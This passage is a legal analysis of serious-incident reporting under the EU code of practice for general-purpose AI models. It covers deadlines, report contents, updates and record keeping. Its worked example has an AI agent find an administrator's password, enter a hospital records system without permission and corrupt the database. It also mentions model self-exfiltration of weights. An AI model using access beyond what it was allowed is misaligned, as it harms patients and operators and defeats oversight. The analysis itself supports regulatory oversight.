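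A company that breaks these promises has not necessarily missed a reporting deadline. The clock in Measure 9.3 does not start when a Signatory should have become aware, so a company that failed to search has departed from Measure 9.1, while one that knew and did not report has departed from Measure 9.3. The AI Office may find the failure to search easier to prove, because it would not need to show what anyone knew and because Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to keep track of their processes and key decisions so that they can show them on request. The AI Office can also alert a company to an event by writing to it, after which the company could hardly claim that it had no reason to investigate.

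### Counting the days

The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971) sets the EU's general rules on deadlines. The day of the triggering event does not count towards the period. Weekends and public holidays count, but a period that would end on one of them runs to the end of the next working day. Any period of two days or more must include at least two working days.

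This Regulation applies to acts of the Council or the Commission. The Commission endorsed the Code but did not enact it, so the Regulation does not apply directly to Commitment 9. It does apply to binding deadlines such as the GDPR's 72 hours, for which the EDPB cites it. The medical-device guidance uses a similar method. The AI Office may well count the Code's days the same way, but Signatories cannot rely on that.

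The Code's own wording settles one point. Samwald and colleagues used "business days" for several other deadlines, such as the five in which a company must give the AI Office its safety framework, but plain "days" in Measure 9.3. Weekends therefore count. Whether a deadline that falls on a Sunday moves to Monday remains open, and it makes the biggest difference to the two-day window:

| Day of awareness | Due by plain calendar count | Due under Regulation 1182/71 |
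|---|---|---|
| Monday | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Tuesday | Thursday | Thursday |
| Wednesday | Friday | Friday |
| Thursday | Saturday | Monday |
| Friday | Sunday | Tuesday |
| Saturday | Monday | Tuesday |
| Sunday | Tuesday | Tuesday |

A company that becomes aware on a Friday would thus have twice as long to report under the Regulation. Apart from public holidays, the Regulation would extend the longer windows by at most a weekend. For example, a ten-day window that opens on a Wednesday ends on a Saturday, and the Regulation would move the deadline to Monday.

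The public holidays that count would be those of the place where the company has to act, which for a report to the AI Office presumably means the Commission's own. An American company would get no extra day for Thanksgiving. The Code does not specify a time zone, and midnight in Brussels is usually three in the afternoon in California. The safe course is to count calendar days in Brussels time and rely on the Regulation only to defend a late report.

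### "Save in exceptional circumstances"

The deadlines for the initial report apply "save in exceptional circumstances". The Code does not define the phrase or give an example. It also does not specify who decides whether circumstances are exceptional, whether the Signatory must explain the delay, or when the report is due instead. The exception appears only in the sentence on initial reports, so it does not cover the four-weekly updates or the final report.

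The Code lets a Signatory submit its safety report on a new model up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith and the Signatory supplies an interim report without delay. Under the GDPR, an organisation that takes longer than 72 hours to report a personal data breach must give reasons for the delay with its notification. Measure 9.3 has no equivalent of either rule.

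The exception should still be narrow. Under the chapter's recitals, Signatories accept that its Measures are meant to help assess and mitigate systemic risk, and late reports do not help with that. A difficult investigation cannot be enough to justify a delay, because most investigations will be difficult and Signatories may file incomplete reports. More plausible grounds are an attack that has shut down the company's systems, or a police request to keep an operation secret for a few days.

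Even then, the exception removes only the Code's fixed deadline, and Article 55 still requires a report without undue delay. A Signatory that needs more time would be wise to send the AI Office a short message before the deadline, giving the reason and a new date.

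## Choosing among the four deadlines

Measure 9.3 sets four reporting deadlines, each for a different kind of harm. Once a Signatory knows that its model was involved, it has to decide which one or more of the four descriptions fit the incident. For all four, a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough. The initial report covers the same seven points in every case, so the choice mainly affects the date. Signatories also commit to reporting "without undue delay", so a company that has everything it needs on day three has no good reason to wait until day 15.

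### Two days for critical infrastructure

The shortest deadline, two days, applies to "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". Suppose a railway uses an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself through software tools) to update its signalling, and the agent wrecks junction control equipment that will take two years to replace. If the Signatory learns on a Tuesday that its model was involved, the report is due on Thursday.

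The Code defines neither adjective. For "serious", the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives examples ranging from an imminent threat to life to "disruption in social and economic activities", which could describe almost any large outage. It also gives a more usable test based on NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. NIS2 requires operators of essential services to notify their authorities of significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. If an operator has done so because of severe operational disruption, the Commission would treat the disruption as serious under the AI Act too. A Signatory can therefore ask the operator whether it has made such a notification, and may get an answer before its own two-day deadline.

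"Irreversible" is harder to judge, because on the second day engineers are usually still finding out what is broken. Whether lost records can be recovered may depend on backups that nobody has tested yet. The Code's suspicion standard does not clearly help, because it covers a suspected "causal relationship between their model and the disruption". It lowers the proof needed to show that the model caused the disruption, but not to show that the damage is permanent. A company that is sure its model caused an outage, but unsure whether the damage is permanent, could argue that it does not have to report yet.

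The Commission's draft rejects that argument for high-risk systems. In one of the Code's recitals, Signatories accept that the chapter should be read in line with AI Office guidance on the Act, and the AI Office is unlikely to read the same words more leniently in the Code.

A cautious company files on the second day and says it does not yet know whether the damage is permanent, since Measure 9.2 lets Signatories note what information they do not yet have. The duty, as act legal puts it, is "to report what is known, not to know the unknowable immediately". Without some limit, though, companies would report every large outage in which they could not strictly rule out permanent damage. A workable test is whether someone who knows the damaged equipment or data thinks permanent loss is a real possibility.

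### Five days for a cybersecurity breach

The five-day deadline covers "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". For example, an intruder might use an engineer's stolen password to copy a model's weights to a server abroad.

The glossary defines exfiltration more broadly than theft. It includes "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage, whether by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. The definition therefore seems to cover an intruder who opened the store but copied nothing. The glossary does not define "associated assets", but they probably include the code needed to run the model.

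Theft fits awkwardly with the condition that the model's involvement "led to" the breach, because a stolen model did not cause the breach. But Samwald and colleagues listed exfiltration by unauthorised actors as an example, so they must have regarded a stolen model as involved. The theft may also happen long before release. The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities, and that the provider's later development continues the same model. Weights stolen halfway through training could therefore belong to the same model the company starts selling months later. It is disputed how far the duty extends to unreleased models, and whether the Act covers breaches at all.

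The Code does not define "serious" here either, but the glossary defines "including", in this chapter, as introducing examples "to be understood as the minimum required by the term referred to". On that definition, any exfiltration of weights is a serious breach, with no further test of severity. "Serious" must still limit which cyberattacks count, because people probably use popular models for phishing every day, and an equally literal reading would make every one of those attacks a serious breach. The Signatory has to decide where the limit lies.

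The draft guidance suggests considering the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm when judging seriousness in general. A Signatory could also use the NIS2 test of whether an incident has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption. A cautious Signatory would report any attack in which its model helped shut down or take over another organisation's systems. For smaller attacks, it would keep a dated note of why it did not report them.

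### Ten days for a death

The ten-day deadline applies to "a death of a person", with no qualifying adjective to interpret. If a man mixes two cleaning products on a chatbot's advice and the fumes kill him, the Signatory has ten days to report it. The deadline would be the same if a thousand people died. The only doubt is about causation. If the logs show advice that matches the way the person died, a cautious company would file without waiting for a coroner.

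### Fifteen days for other serious harm

The longest deadline covers "serious harm to a person's health (mental and/or physical)", serious harm to property or the environment, and infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights. It would apply, for example, if a woman with diabetes stopped taking insulin because a chatbot told her to, and spent a week in hospital.

The Code allows more time to report some violations of fundamental rights than the parallel rules for high-risk AI systems do. Under Article 73, a provider has only two days to report a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", which roughly means unlawful conduct that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. Measure 9.3 has no such category. If recruitment software built on a Signatory's model screens out applicants by ethnicity in three countries, the software maker may have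 two days to tell a national authority, while the Signatory has 15 to tell the AI Office. National authorities must pass reports of serious incidents to the Commission immediately, so if the Signatory uses all 15 days, the Commission may already have known about the incident for almost two weeks.

### Why a death gets longer than a breach

A company has five days to report a break-in that hurt nobody and 10 to report a death. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the deadlines as two to 15 days "depending on the severity of the incident", which does not explain this difference. Part of the explanation is historical. The two-, 10- and 15-day deadlines match those in Article 73, which follow older rules on medical devices. Article 73 has no five-day deadline, so the Code's drafters added one and made it shorter than the existing deadline for deaths.

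The best justification for giving breaches a shorter deadline than deaths is that a fast warning can do more good after a breach. A thief can pass on stolen weights within hours, and an attack that worked against one company may work against others until they fix the flaw. By contrast, nobody can undo a death, and establishing whether a model contributed to it may require medical records and long conversation logs. The Code's focus on systemic risk also supports the shorter deadline, since a stolen model is more likely than a single death to lead to large-scale harm.

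This reasoning does not fit every case. The two-day deadline applies only to irreversible damage, so a warning comes too late for the equipment already lost, although it may protect other sites that use the same agent. A death may also be a sign of continuing danger. If a health app has recommended a lethal dose to one user, it may be recommending it to others, and ten days is a long time to wait. In such a case the company should go by "without undue delay" rather than the day count, and report as soon as it sees that the fault has not been fixed.

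### Several harms, worsening harms and wrong classifications

Measure 9.3 contains no rule for an incident that causes several kinds of harm. It lists four triggers, each with its own deadline, and joins them with "and", so the natural reading is that each deadline applies independently and the first report is due by the earliest one. Because the required contents are the same, a single report filed by that date can meet the deadlines for all the harms it describes, but not for harms the company has not yet discovered.

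Choosing a deadline is harder when a harm worsens. Suppose a Signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident that put a user in hospital, and the user dies 12 days later. Read literally, the ten-day deadline for a death runs from when the Signatory became aware of its model's involvement in the incident, so it expired two days before the user died. That cannot have been the intention, and the sensible reading is that the Signatory has a new ten days from when it knows of the death and reasonably suspects a link.

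If an injured person dies after the Signatory has reported the injury, the Signatory might treat the death as new information for its next intermediate report. The AI Office could then wait up to four weeks to learn of the death, although a death reported on its own would have to reach it within ten days. Sending an update within those ten days avoids the problem.

When a company has chosen the wrong deadline, much depends on why. Suppose it classifies a wiped customer database as property damage, which gives it 15 days to report, and discovers on day nine that its model used stolen credentials to break in. If it had no earlier evidence of this, it can fairly argue that the five-day deadline for a breach starts on day nine. If it had the login records on the first day but overlooked them, it has probably missed that deadline. The Code does not draw this distinction, and the AI Office might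 not accept it, so a company that relies on it will need to show when it received each piece of information.

Overestimating the harm is a less serious mistake than underestimating it. A company that reports a cyberattack and later finds that the cause was an ordinary software fault can correct the record in its next report, although the Code has no procedure for withdrawing a report.

### A worked example: the hospital outage

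In a hypothetical case, an IT contractor uses an agent built on a Signatory's model to maintain user accounts for a network of three hospitals. Over a weekend, the agent finds an administrator's password, uses it to enter the patient-record system without permission, and corrupts the database. The hospitals lose access to their records. On Monday 1 March 2027, the contractor sends the Signatory logs showing what the agent did. Nobody yet knows whether the backups are intact.

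On Thursday 4 March, the hospitals report that a patient died on Tuesday after receiving a drug she was allergic to. The allergy warning was in the records that staff could not open. The Signatory links the death to its model the same day.

The dates below are in plain calendar days.

| Harm | Counted from | Report due | Filing that meets the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 1 March | Wednesday 3 March | Initial report filed by 3 March |
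| Serious cybersecurity breach | 1 March | Saturday 6 March | The same report, if it describes the break-in |
| Death | 4 March | Sunday 14 March | A further report on the death |

The Signatory should file on 3 March. Patient records that nobody can reliably restore are among the Commission's examples of irreversible damage, and permanent loss is a real possibility until someone tests the backups. The report should describe both the outage and the break-in and state that the condition of the backups is unknown. It then meets both the two-day and five-day deadlines.

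Suppose the hospitals restore everything from backup on 5 March, so the disruption was not irreversible. The report was not wasted, because the Signatory would still have had to report the break-in by the next day. If it had waited until 6 March and the backups had failed, it would have met the deadline for the breach but missed the one for critical infrastructure by three days. Even with good backups, the AI Office could object that the Signatory should have filed on 3 March, when it was unclear whether the disruption could be reversed.

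The report of 3 March cannot cover the death, which the Signatory did not know about. An intermediate report isn't due until 31 March, four weeks after the initial one, so the Signatory should send a further report by Sunday 14 March. It can be a single document, marked as both an update on the outage and an initial report on the death. The literal wording counts ten days from awareness of the model's involvement in the incident, which would make the deadline Thursday 11 March. Filing by then meets the deadline on either reading and avoids the question of whether a Sunday deadline moves to Monday.

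### Grouping similar incidents

Measure 9.3 allows a Signatory to include "multiple similar serious incidents" in the reports on the first one if they occur "within the reporting timelines" and the Signatory keeps to the timetable for the first. For example, if a fault in a model causes a health app to give 40 users the same wrong dose, the Signatory can cover all 40 incidents in one series of reports.

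In the hospital example, the patient's death is a further harm from the same outage, not a second incident, so the Signatory does not need the grouping rule to describe the outage and the death together.

The Code does not explain what makes incidents similar. It would be reasonable to group events that involve the same model, kind of failure and kind of harm. It is less clear whether to group an injury and a death from the same wrong dose, because they have different deadlines. The Code also does not specify whether "the reporting timelines" end with the initial report or continue until the final one. The rule refers to the "report(s)" of the first incident, which suggests that Signatories can add later incidents to intermediate reports as well.

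Grouping incidents under that broader reading can delay urgent reports. Suppose the same contractor's agent corrupts the records of a second hospital network, and the Signatory finds out on 10 March. The Signatory must report the second outage by 12 March if it counts as a separate incident that may be irreversible, but could wait for the intermediate report due on 31 March if it counts as an addition to the first. The AI Office would need to hear quickly about a second network failing in the same way, so the broader reading fits poorly with the Code's aim of mitigating systemic risk.

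A cautious Signatory would group incidents only when doing so does not delay any report. Grouping would still save work when several events happen close together. If two users die from the same advice and the Signatory learns of the deaths on days one and eight, it can report both by day 11, a week before the second report would otherwise be due.

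## Writing the initial report

The Signatory in the hospital example has to file by Wednesday 3 March, when nobody has tested the backups and its staff have had the logs for two days. Measure 9.2 lists seven things the initial report must cover and includes four rules that let a company report an event it does not yet understand.

### What a company may leave open

Signatories report "to the best of their knowledge", which means they commit to an honest account of what they know on the day they file, even if it later turns out to be wrong. If the company writes on 3 March that the agent guessed a password, then learns on 8 March that the agent read it in a script, the company has kept its commitment as long as it corrects the account in its next report.

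A company that lacks some of the information must record that in the report. It can write "unknown" but cannot leave the entry blank, because the AI Office could not tell whether anyone had looked. A good entry also includes who could supply the missing fact and when. The rule refers to the whole list in the Measure, so the initial report should probably also mention that the root cause analysis is still to come.

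Signatories may redact only what other EU law requires them to, usually personal data under the GDPR. The AI Office rarely needs a patient's name, so the company can give an age and a condition instead. A non-disclosure agreement with a customer or an American court order does not justify redaction. Trade secrecy does not justify it either, since EU law does not forbid a company to disclose its own secrets, and Article 55 requires the Commission to keep them confidential. Under the Code, companies may also redact parts of the Model Report, the safety file on each model, where national security law requires it, but the rules on incident reports contain no such exception.

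Finally, the level of detail should be "appropriate for the severity of the incident". This is hard to reconcile with the deadlines, because a company has the least time to report the loss of critical infrastructure, which deserves a great deal of detail. The sensible solution is to file a short first report and a fuller one within days, instead of waiting the four weeks that the Code allows.

### The seven points

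The table shows how the Signatory in the hospital example might complete each point on 3 March, and how a company that wanted to reveal little might do so.

| Point | Useful entry | Evasive entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Started Saturday 27 February, 23:40 Brussels time, when the agent first entered the records system. Not over. | Late February. |
| 2. Harm and victims | Three hospitals have no access to patient records. No known injuries, but the hospitals are still checking. Condition of backups unknown. | A third party's customers had a service interruption. |
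| 3. Chain of events | The contractor told the agent to delete unused accounts. The agent found an administrator's password, logged in and overwrote part of the database. Reason unknown. | An integration behaved unexpectedly. |
| 4. Model | Name, version and release date. The contractor reached it through the programming interface and added its own instructions and tools. | One of the company's language models. |
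| 5. Evidence of involvement | The contractor's log of the agent's commands, and the company's own record of the same requests. Hospitals' database logs requested on 2 March, not yet received. | The company is reviewing relevant material. |
| 6. Response | The contractor stopped the agent at the three hospitals on 1 March, at the company's request. By 5 March the company will identify and warn other customers whose agents have similar access. | The company takes safety seriously and is strengthening its safeguards. |
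| 7. Recommendations | Warn other hospitals that use this contractor to suspend the agent and test their backups. | None. |

The Code does not specify whether an incident's start date is the date of the model's error or of the harm. If a user dies weeks after a chatbot gave bad advice, the company should give both dates and label them. It should be careful with the end date, because the final report is due 60 days after the incident is resolved and the AI Office might treat an early end date as the date of resolution. The seven points do not include the day the company became aware of its model's involvement, but the AI Office needs that date to check whether the report is on time, so a company that files on time has good reason to add it.

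Information about the harm usually comes from others, so early figures will be rough. A range with a source, such as 30 to 50 patients according to the hospitals, is more useful than a promise of an exact number later. Under the Code, a Signatory can report an "affected group" instead of individual victims. This helps when, for example, recruitment software screens out applicants by ethnicity, because the software maker holds the applicants' data and the Signatory may never see it. After a theft of model weights, there may be no victim yet, but the Signatory can describe what the thief could do with the model.

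The chain of events describes what happened and in what order, while the root cause analysis explains why the model produced those outputs. Within a few days, a company can usually build a timeline from its logs, though with gaps. It should separate what is in its records from what a customer told it and what its staff infer. Starting the account with the contractor leaving a password in a script makes the incident look like the contractor's fault. If another customer had complained of similar behaviour a month earlier, the account should start with that complaint.

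A company that runs its models on its own servers should be able to say on the first day which model was involved. A product name is not enough, because one product may pass requests to several models and a company may update a model without renaming it. The entry should also state which safeguards were switched on. For a model that anyone can download, the company's only source may be whoever was running the copy, and if so, the company should say that.

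For evidence, the Code requires only "a description of material available". The company can therefore list its logs without attaching them, which might be quicker than redacting them. The most valuable part of the entry may be its description of evidence that the company does not have. If the company reports who holds the missing logs and when they will be deleted, the AI Office or a national authority may be able to step in before then.

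The entry on the company's response deserves the most care, because corrective measures are the only content that Article 55 itself names. In September 2026, speaking about OpenAI's reported filing on the German wiki, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan, according to The Next Web. Outsiders have not seen the report, so they cannot tell whether he was criticising it. To meet his standard, the entry would need to give each action, its date, the models or customers it covers and how the company will check that it worked. This detail lets the AI Office check a month later whether the company did what it promised, which a phrase like "strengthening its safeguards" does not.

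A company can also promise too much, for example by writing that it will release a retrained model within a week. If the change is large enough to undermine the company's earlier case that the model's risks are acceptable, the Code requires a full new risk assessment and an updated Model Report before the changed model goes on the market. A week is unlikely to be enough for both. Limiting the agent's access or blocking a type of request is usually quicker.

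A hurried fix can also destroy evidence. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidance for high-risk systems bars a provider from altering the system before telling the authorities. The Code has no equivalent rule, and a company should not leave a dangerous model running to preserve evidence. But it can keep a copy of the old version and record in the report what it changed and when.

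The last point is unusual because the regulated company advises its regulator on what to do. "None" is often an honest answer, but it is evasive if the company knows that others face the same danger and that an official warning would reach them faster than its own. A company could also ask the authorities to obtain logs from a customer that refuses to hand them over, or to keep an attack method secret until other companies have fixed the vulnerability.

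### The Commission's template

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that it came in PDF and Word formats and that the Commission expected it to promote consistent and transparent reporting. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the template's fields follow the information required under Commitment 9, and providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c). It is therefore also useful to providers that have not signed the Code.

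The fields correspond in content to the nine points of Measure 9.2, so a company that has drafted the seven entries above has enough for an initial report. It can mark the other two, the root cause analysis and related patterns from monitoring, as pending.

The template apparently does not distinguish between the three stages of reporting. act legal remarks that, since the Code requires staged reports, "one would expect" a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems has such a field, with the options initial, follow-up, combined initial and final, and final. It also has space for the authority's reference number for the incident and the date of the next report.

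A Signatory can make up for the missing field by writing the report's stage, the date of the next report and the reference of any earlier filing at the top of the document. Otherwise the AI Office might have to work out from the contents whether a second document about the same outage updates the first or replaces it. The combined option could also be useful under the Code. If a Signatory has resolved and explained an incident before the first deadline, Measure 9.3 does not prevent it from covering all nine points in one report.

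### Who receives the report

Providers send every report to the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they must submit it through EU SEND, an online platform that protects the confidentiality and integrity of documents and confirms who sent them. An authorised representative, the person or firm in the EU that acts for a provider based elsewhere, can file the report on the provider's behalf.

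Companies file incident reports on the same platform they use to notify the Commission of systemic-risk models and to submit their safety frameworks and Model Reports. A Signatory's legal department has therefore probably used it before, but the incident team may not have. With a two-day deadline, a company should make sure beforehand that more than one person can file, including at weekends.

Informal contact with the AI Office does not replace a report. According to Euractiv, OpenAI was already in contact with the office about the RubyGems case when a Commission spokesperson said that the company had not filed a report.

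The Code and Article 55 are less clear about when a report must also go to national competent authorities, the bodies that enforce the Act in each member state. The Code requires this "as applicable" and Article 55 "as appropriate", without defining either phrase. *Recital 115* (ai-act-law.eu), part of the Act's preamble, mentions reports to the Commission "and national competent authorities" without qualification, but a recital cannot override an article.

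A reasonable test is whether the incident happened in an identifiable country whose authority could act on it. The hospital outage meets this test because the authority there may have to deal with the contractor and the hospitals. A theft of model weights from a server in California probably does not. If a Signatory also sells its own high-risk system, it must report separately to the national authority under Article 73, even if it has already filed with the AI Office.

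A report filed through EU SEND goes to the AI Office and may not reach a national authority. The company should send that authority a separate copy and tell both recipients who else has the report.

### What "not an admission" protects

Submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to both the Commission and the Code's recitals. act legal compares this with data-breach notifications under the GDPR, which do not automatically lead to sanctions. The AI Office should therefore not treat the mere existence of a report as evidence of a breach.

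The code's recital does not stop the AI Office from using what a report contains, such as a disclosure that the company ignored three earlier complaints about the same fault. A recital in a voluntary code also does not bind a court hearing a victim's claim for damages. Company lawyers will therefore want to cut anything that sounds like an explanation.

Much of that caution is unnecessary in an initial report, because none of the seven points requires the company to say who was at fault or whether it broke the law. The company can write that the agent logged in at 23:40 with an administrator's password, and that the company does not yet know why. This admits only what the logs would show anyway. Without it, the report would not give the AI Office the chain of events and would depart from Measure 9.2.

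### Misleading reports and the fine

Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, in the same point that covers failure to answer a formal request for information. An incident report is not an answer to a request, since the company files it under Article 55 without being asked. The Next Web describes the power to fine without limiting it to particular documents.

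The narrower reading also makes better sense. If the fine for incomplete information applied to initial reports, a Signatory could be fined for following the Code's instruction to write "unknown".

A company that files a false report would gain little from this argument. Article 55 requires providers to report relevant information, and a report that hides the main facts does not do that. The Commission could treat such a report as an infringement of Article 55 itself, which carries the same maximum fine. An honest mistake that the company corrects promptly is unlikely to count as intentional or negligent.

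A thin report may also lead to a formal request for information, and the fine for misleading information clearly applies to the answer. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which draws on press reports, says the office wrote to the two companies after finding the documents they had volunteered about the summer's breaches insufficient. Those documents may not have been incident reports, but a company that leaves an awkward fact out of its initial report may have to supply it weeks later, in an answer that the AI Office can compare with the original.

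## Intermediate and final reports

The Signatory in the hospital example filed its initial report on Wednesday 3 March 2027, listing the condition of the backups and the reason for the agent's behaviour as unknown. Under Measure 9.3, it must update that report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Its final report is due no later than 60 days after resolution. A national authority that received the initial report should also receive the updates and the final report.

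### The four-weekly update

An intermediate report corrects the initial one and adds anything else the company has learned on the nine points of Measure 9.2, including the cause and any patterns found in monitoring, which the initial report can omit. If the company establishes on 20 March that the agent read the password in a script, that finding belongs in the update due on 31 March, even if the full analysis takes until summer. The next update is due on 28 April.

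A company must file intermediate reports while the incident is unresolved, even if it has nothing new to report. In that case, a useful update would cover what staff have tried, what they are waiting for and from whom. Where the systemic risk is lower, the Code's recitals allow less detail, so the update can be short.

It is unclear whether an early update moves the next due date, because the phrase "at least every four weeks after the initial report" can be read either way. On the strictest count, the company had to report the patient's death by 11 March. If that report also counts as the first intermediate report, the next one might be due on 8 April instead of 31 March. The company can avoid the question by keeping to the original dates, which requires one extra short document.

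Four weeks is only a maximum, like the deadlines for the initial report. If the company learns on 10 March that a second contractor's agent has the same access, the AI Office should not have to wait three weeks to hear about it.

Once the incident is resolved, no further updates are due until the final report. If the last update came almost four weeks before resolution, the AI Office could go nearly three months without hearing from the Signatory. The Signatory also doesn't have to announce that it considers an incident resolved, so the AI Office might not be able to tell a closed incident from a missed update. A short notice giving the date of resolution and the reasons would prevent this.

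### Withdrawing an early claim

A company can withdraw a claim in its next intermediate report. If the hospitals restore everything from backup on 5 March, the update of 31 March should repeat the original statement that the loss might be permanent, give the date of the restoration and the source for it, and conclude that the disruption was not irreversible. The disruption of critical infrastructure is then no longer a ground for reporting, but the break-in and the death still are, so the company continues to send updates every four weeks.

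The company should point out what it changed, because AI Office staff would otherwise have to compare two documents to find the change, and because they may already have warned other hospitals based on the first. The company should also give the date it discovered the error.

Sometimes the whole incident turns out not to be reportable. Suppose the database logs show that one of the contractor's employees corrupted the records and that the agent never logged in. On a literal reading, the company owes no further reports, because no serious incident involved its model. But if it stopped reporting, the AI Office would still have an open report of a grave event. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems has a "Final (Non-reportable incident)" option, with a field for the provider's reasons, and a Signatory could file a similar closing statement. Conflicting logs would not justify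 such a statement, because a reasonable suspicion would remain.

A company may also learn of errors after it submits the final report. Measure 9.3 has no rule for reopening a file, but the duty in Article 55 to report relevant information has no end date, so the company should send a correction.

### What "resolved" means

The four-weekly updates end and the 60 days begin when the incident is resolved, so how long the AI Office waits for a complete account depends on what "resolved" means. A company might consider an incident resolved when the harm ends, when it has fixed the weakness, when it has found the cause, when its corrective measures are in place, or when those measures have proved to work.

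The Code's glossary defines a resolved incident as one for which the Signatory has "adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks, which partly settles the question. The table applies each reading to the hospital example, using invented dates for the company's work after the restoration.

| Reading of "resolved" | Event in the example | Date in 2027 | Four-weekly updates due by then | Final report due |
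|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm ended | Hospitals restore the records | 5 March | None | 4 May |
| Weakness closed | Company stops agents from using passwords they find | 19 March | None | 18 May |
| Cause found | Staff finish their analysis | 12 April | 31 March | 11 June |
| Corrective measures adopted | Last measure in place, risk assessment complete | 30 April | 31 March and 28 April | 29 June |
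| Corrective measures proved to work | Three months pass without a recurrence | 30 July | 31 March, 28 April, 26 May, 23 June and 21 July | 28 September |

The earliest and latest dates for the final report are almost five months apart.

Under the glossary, an incident can remain unresolved after the harm ends, because other customers' agents might still do the same thing. The words "if possible" allow for harm that nobody can undo, such as the patient's death. Without them, a company could never resolve an incident in which someone died.

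Closing the weakness is probably not enough to resolve the incident either. The glossary defines systemic risk assessment as identifying the risks, analysing them and determining whether they are acceptable, and its definitions also cover grammatical variations of each term. So a company that has blocked one route to a password but has not checked what else its agents might do has probably not resolved the incident.

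The definition does not mention the cause, so in principle a company could resolve an incident by withdrawing the model without learning why it behaved as it did. If the model stays on sale, the company will find it hard to judge the remaining risk without at least a rough explanation.

The hardest choice is between measures that the company has adopted and measures that have proved to work. The AI Office does not seem to have interpreted the term, but a report published for the European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), shows how it might. The report interprets Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for risk, by considering the provision's wording, surrounding text and purpose, along with related law. It also applies two principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has practical effect).

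Applied to "resolved", this method favours 30 April, because a company can adopt a measure before anyone knows how well it works. The surrounding text supports the same date, since Signatories have to keep monitoring their models and checking their safeguards after the incident. The purpose of reducing systemic risk is less decisive. A later date means more updates, but an earlier one brings the full report sooner. However, the principle of practical effect rules out measures that have not been put into practice, so a company that has announced a password filter but not switched it on has not adopted it.

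The best reading is therefore that an incident is resolved once the last corrective measure is in operation for every affected customer and the company has completed its risk assessment. The company should test the measure first, but need not wait months to see whether the fault recurs. If the same fault shut down another hospital in June, the company would have to report a new incident, with its own deadline, and explain why the first fix had failed.

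The Signatory decides when an incident is resolved, and the Code does not require the AI Office to agree. Because the start of the 60 days depends on that decision, the Signatory should record who made it, when and on what evidence.

### Files with no end date

Measure 9.3 sets no outer limit. An incident can stay unresolved for years, with 13 updates a year and no final report.

Stolen model weights are the most likely example. A company cannot recover copies that a thief has passed on, just as it cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The words "if possible" apply to rectifying the harm but not to mitigating the systemic risk, so a company cannot treat the incident as resolved merely because it can do little. It could warn likely targets or offer tools that help others defend themselves. The Code lists offering such tools as a possible safety mitigation. Whether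 these steps resolve the incident is a matter of judgement. While the stolen model remains dangerous, the AI Office has good reason to want regular updates.

A company that wants to avoid writing a root cause analysis might also keep a file open on purpose. It would gain little if the analysis were already finished, because it must add new information to its intermediate reports as that information becomes available. It would gain more if it had never properly started the analysis, because the deadline for completing it would not arrive while the file stayed open. The Commission could respond with a formal request for information. Less confrontationally, the company could offer a provisional report on all nine points after, say, six months. The Code does not provide for such a report, but does not prevent it.

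### The final report and point 9

The final report covers all nine points, so it should restate the first seven, with any corrections, instead of referring the reader to earlier filings. In the hospital example, someone who reads only the 29 June report should find the correct dates, the death, the restored records and how the agent got the password. The company can still state in the final report that it could not establish a particular fact, but it should also explain why.

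Point 9 covers related patterns from monitoring, which help the AI Office judge whether the incident was isolated and whether there had been warning signs. Data on near misses can be "individual or aggregate".

Suppose the company searches its logs for January and February 2027 and finds 46 sessions in which other customers' agents came across an administrator's password and tried to use it. In 43, the customer's own access controls stopped the agent. In the other three, the agent got in but changed nothing. Individual data would describe those three sessions. Aggregate data would give the total, the number of sessions searched and the number of attempts after the company introduced its safeguard. The company should also explain how it counted, since the Code's definition of a near miss is loose and a broader search will find more.

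Under Measure 9.2, Signatories also investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents, including the information on the list. They are therefore expected to look for patterns they missed before the incident, though a company that had noticed none of the 46 sessions might argue that it need report only what it had already "detected". The date of discovery is still relevant, because seeing the attempts in January and doing nothing is a different failure from not having looked.

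Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the AI Act does not mention near misses, but Measures 1.3, 2.1 and 7.6 of the Code do. Point 9 also mentions them. Hennis adds that watching public forums, one of the Code's monitoring methods, might have uncovered the agents' messages on the German wiki. If agents that had coordinated on such a site later caused a serious incident, the messages would belong under point 9.

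### Keeping the records

Under Measure 9.4, Signatories keep all relevant information gathered under Commitment 9 for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. They keep the final report of 29 June 2027 until at least 29 June 2032. A customer's complaint from January 2027 predates the outage, so its five years run from the date of the incident.

The Code does not specify whether a long incident is dated from its start or its end. If a file stays open for more than five years, the company could also delete the earliest logs before it has written the final report. Keeping the whole file until five years after the final report avoids both problems.

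The five-year rule does not override other EU law, including the GDPR. A company that holds patients' names should remove them if it does not need them and keep the rest of the record.

The rule protects information that the company has already gathered, but does not specify how long the company must keep logs that nobody has yet connected to an incident. The law firm act legal links retention to the commitment to track information before any harm occurs. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and learns of a death after 40 days, it may have nothing left to retain.

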